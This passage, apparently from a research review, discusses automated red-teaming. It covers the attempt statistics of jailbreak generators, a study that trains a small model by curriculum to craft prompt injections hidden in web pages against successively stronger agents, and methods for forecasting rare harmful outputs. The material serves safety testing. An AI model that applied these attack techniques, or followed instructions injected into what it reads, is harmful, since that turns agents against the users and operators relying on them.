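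However, the generator had 2,000 attempts per request and needed only one success. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance, 2,000 attempts succeed 86% of the time and 100 attempts only 10% of the time. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would record a false success on 18% of requests after 2,000 attempts. The paper's estimates of computation show the generator to be far more efficient than the per-prompt attacks, but they leave out running the target on all these candidates.

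In a test on ChatGPT-5, each method had 100 attempts per request. The generator succeeded on 53% of requests, Best-of-N on 13%, and GCG on 4% using prompts optimised on a Llama model. The equal number of attempts makes this comparison fairer, although GCG was designed for direct access to its target model.

### When the attacker never succeeds

A generator that learns by trial and error needs some successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The attacker in the paper is a small language model that receives a reward of 1 when an injection works and 0 when it fails. It learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all fail.

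If the attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and compares 16 at a time, only about one group in 600 contains a success. At a success rate of 5%, more than half of the groups do. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a series of increasingly resistant models. Success here means at least one working injection in ten attempts:

| Models used in training, in order | Tested on | Success |
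|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.0% |

Training against a weaker target helps only if its weaknesses overlap with those of the stronger one. Uesato and colleagues stated this condition for their agents, and the failures in the table show it again. An attacker can learn to defeat GPT-4o mini, but what it learns hardly ever works on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the next stage of training again starts with almost no successes. Before each stage, Yin and colleagues check for overlap by testing whether the current attacker succeeds at least once against the next model.

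The final attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against, with success rates from 21.8% to 95.4%. It succeeded less often on unfamiliar tasks. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, it succeeded on 58.3% of cases in the category it had trained on, and on 45.0% and 31.7% in two other categories. The main comparisons are with other trained attackers, so they don't show how well a separate search for each case would have worked.

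Training takes a large share of the computation. *AutoPI* (2026) estimates that this attacker needs 78 hours of training and then about 1.8 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt. AutoDojo, an attacker that needs no training, uses about 2.9 seconds per attempt, so the trained attacker would use less time in total only after roughly 255,000 attempts. AutoPI's own attacker also needs no training and uses 0.6 seconds, so the trained attacker would use more time per attempt however many attempts it made. It could still use less time per success if it succeeded often enough.

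### Forecasting what a search has missed

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts may still give some when it answers millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each prompt has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt whose answers all looked safe in a small test may still have a p of one in 10,000.

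The forecast depends on how the highest values of p grow with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester could make this forecast without seeing a single harmful answer, as long as they can calculate p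 from the model's word probabilities.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models about dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

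Forecasts can also guide a search. A fixed amount of computation can produce many prompts from a weaker generator or fewer from a better one, and Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between the two. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the risk found by the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, their choice was correct 79% of the time.

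Measuring p is slow when many different answers would count as harmful, because the tester has to sample each prompt repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce this work. Answers are drawn from an altered, less safe version of the model and weighted by how likely the original model was to give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The less safe model serves the same purpose as the weaker agents of Uesato and colleagues, and like them it can miss kinds of failure that the original would produce.

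Their results show that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The straight line has to continue beyond the tested prompts, and the test has to include the riskiest kinds of prompt. Suppose one dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 20,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts in real use will almost certainly contain some. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be much too low.

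The forecast also doesn't cover an attacker who adapts, because Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. An optimiser can search beyond that source, but they point out that it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss likely ones because it searches in the wrong place or gets stuck. A forecast from ordinary prompts can reveal a risk that such a search missed, but a low forecast doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.
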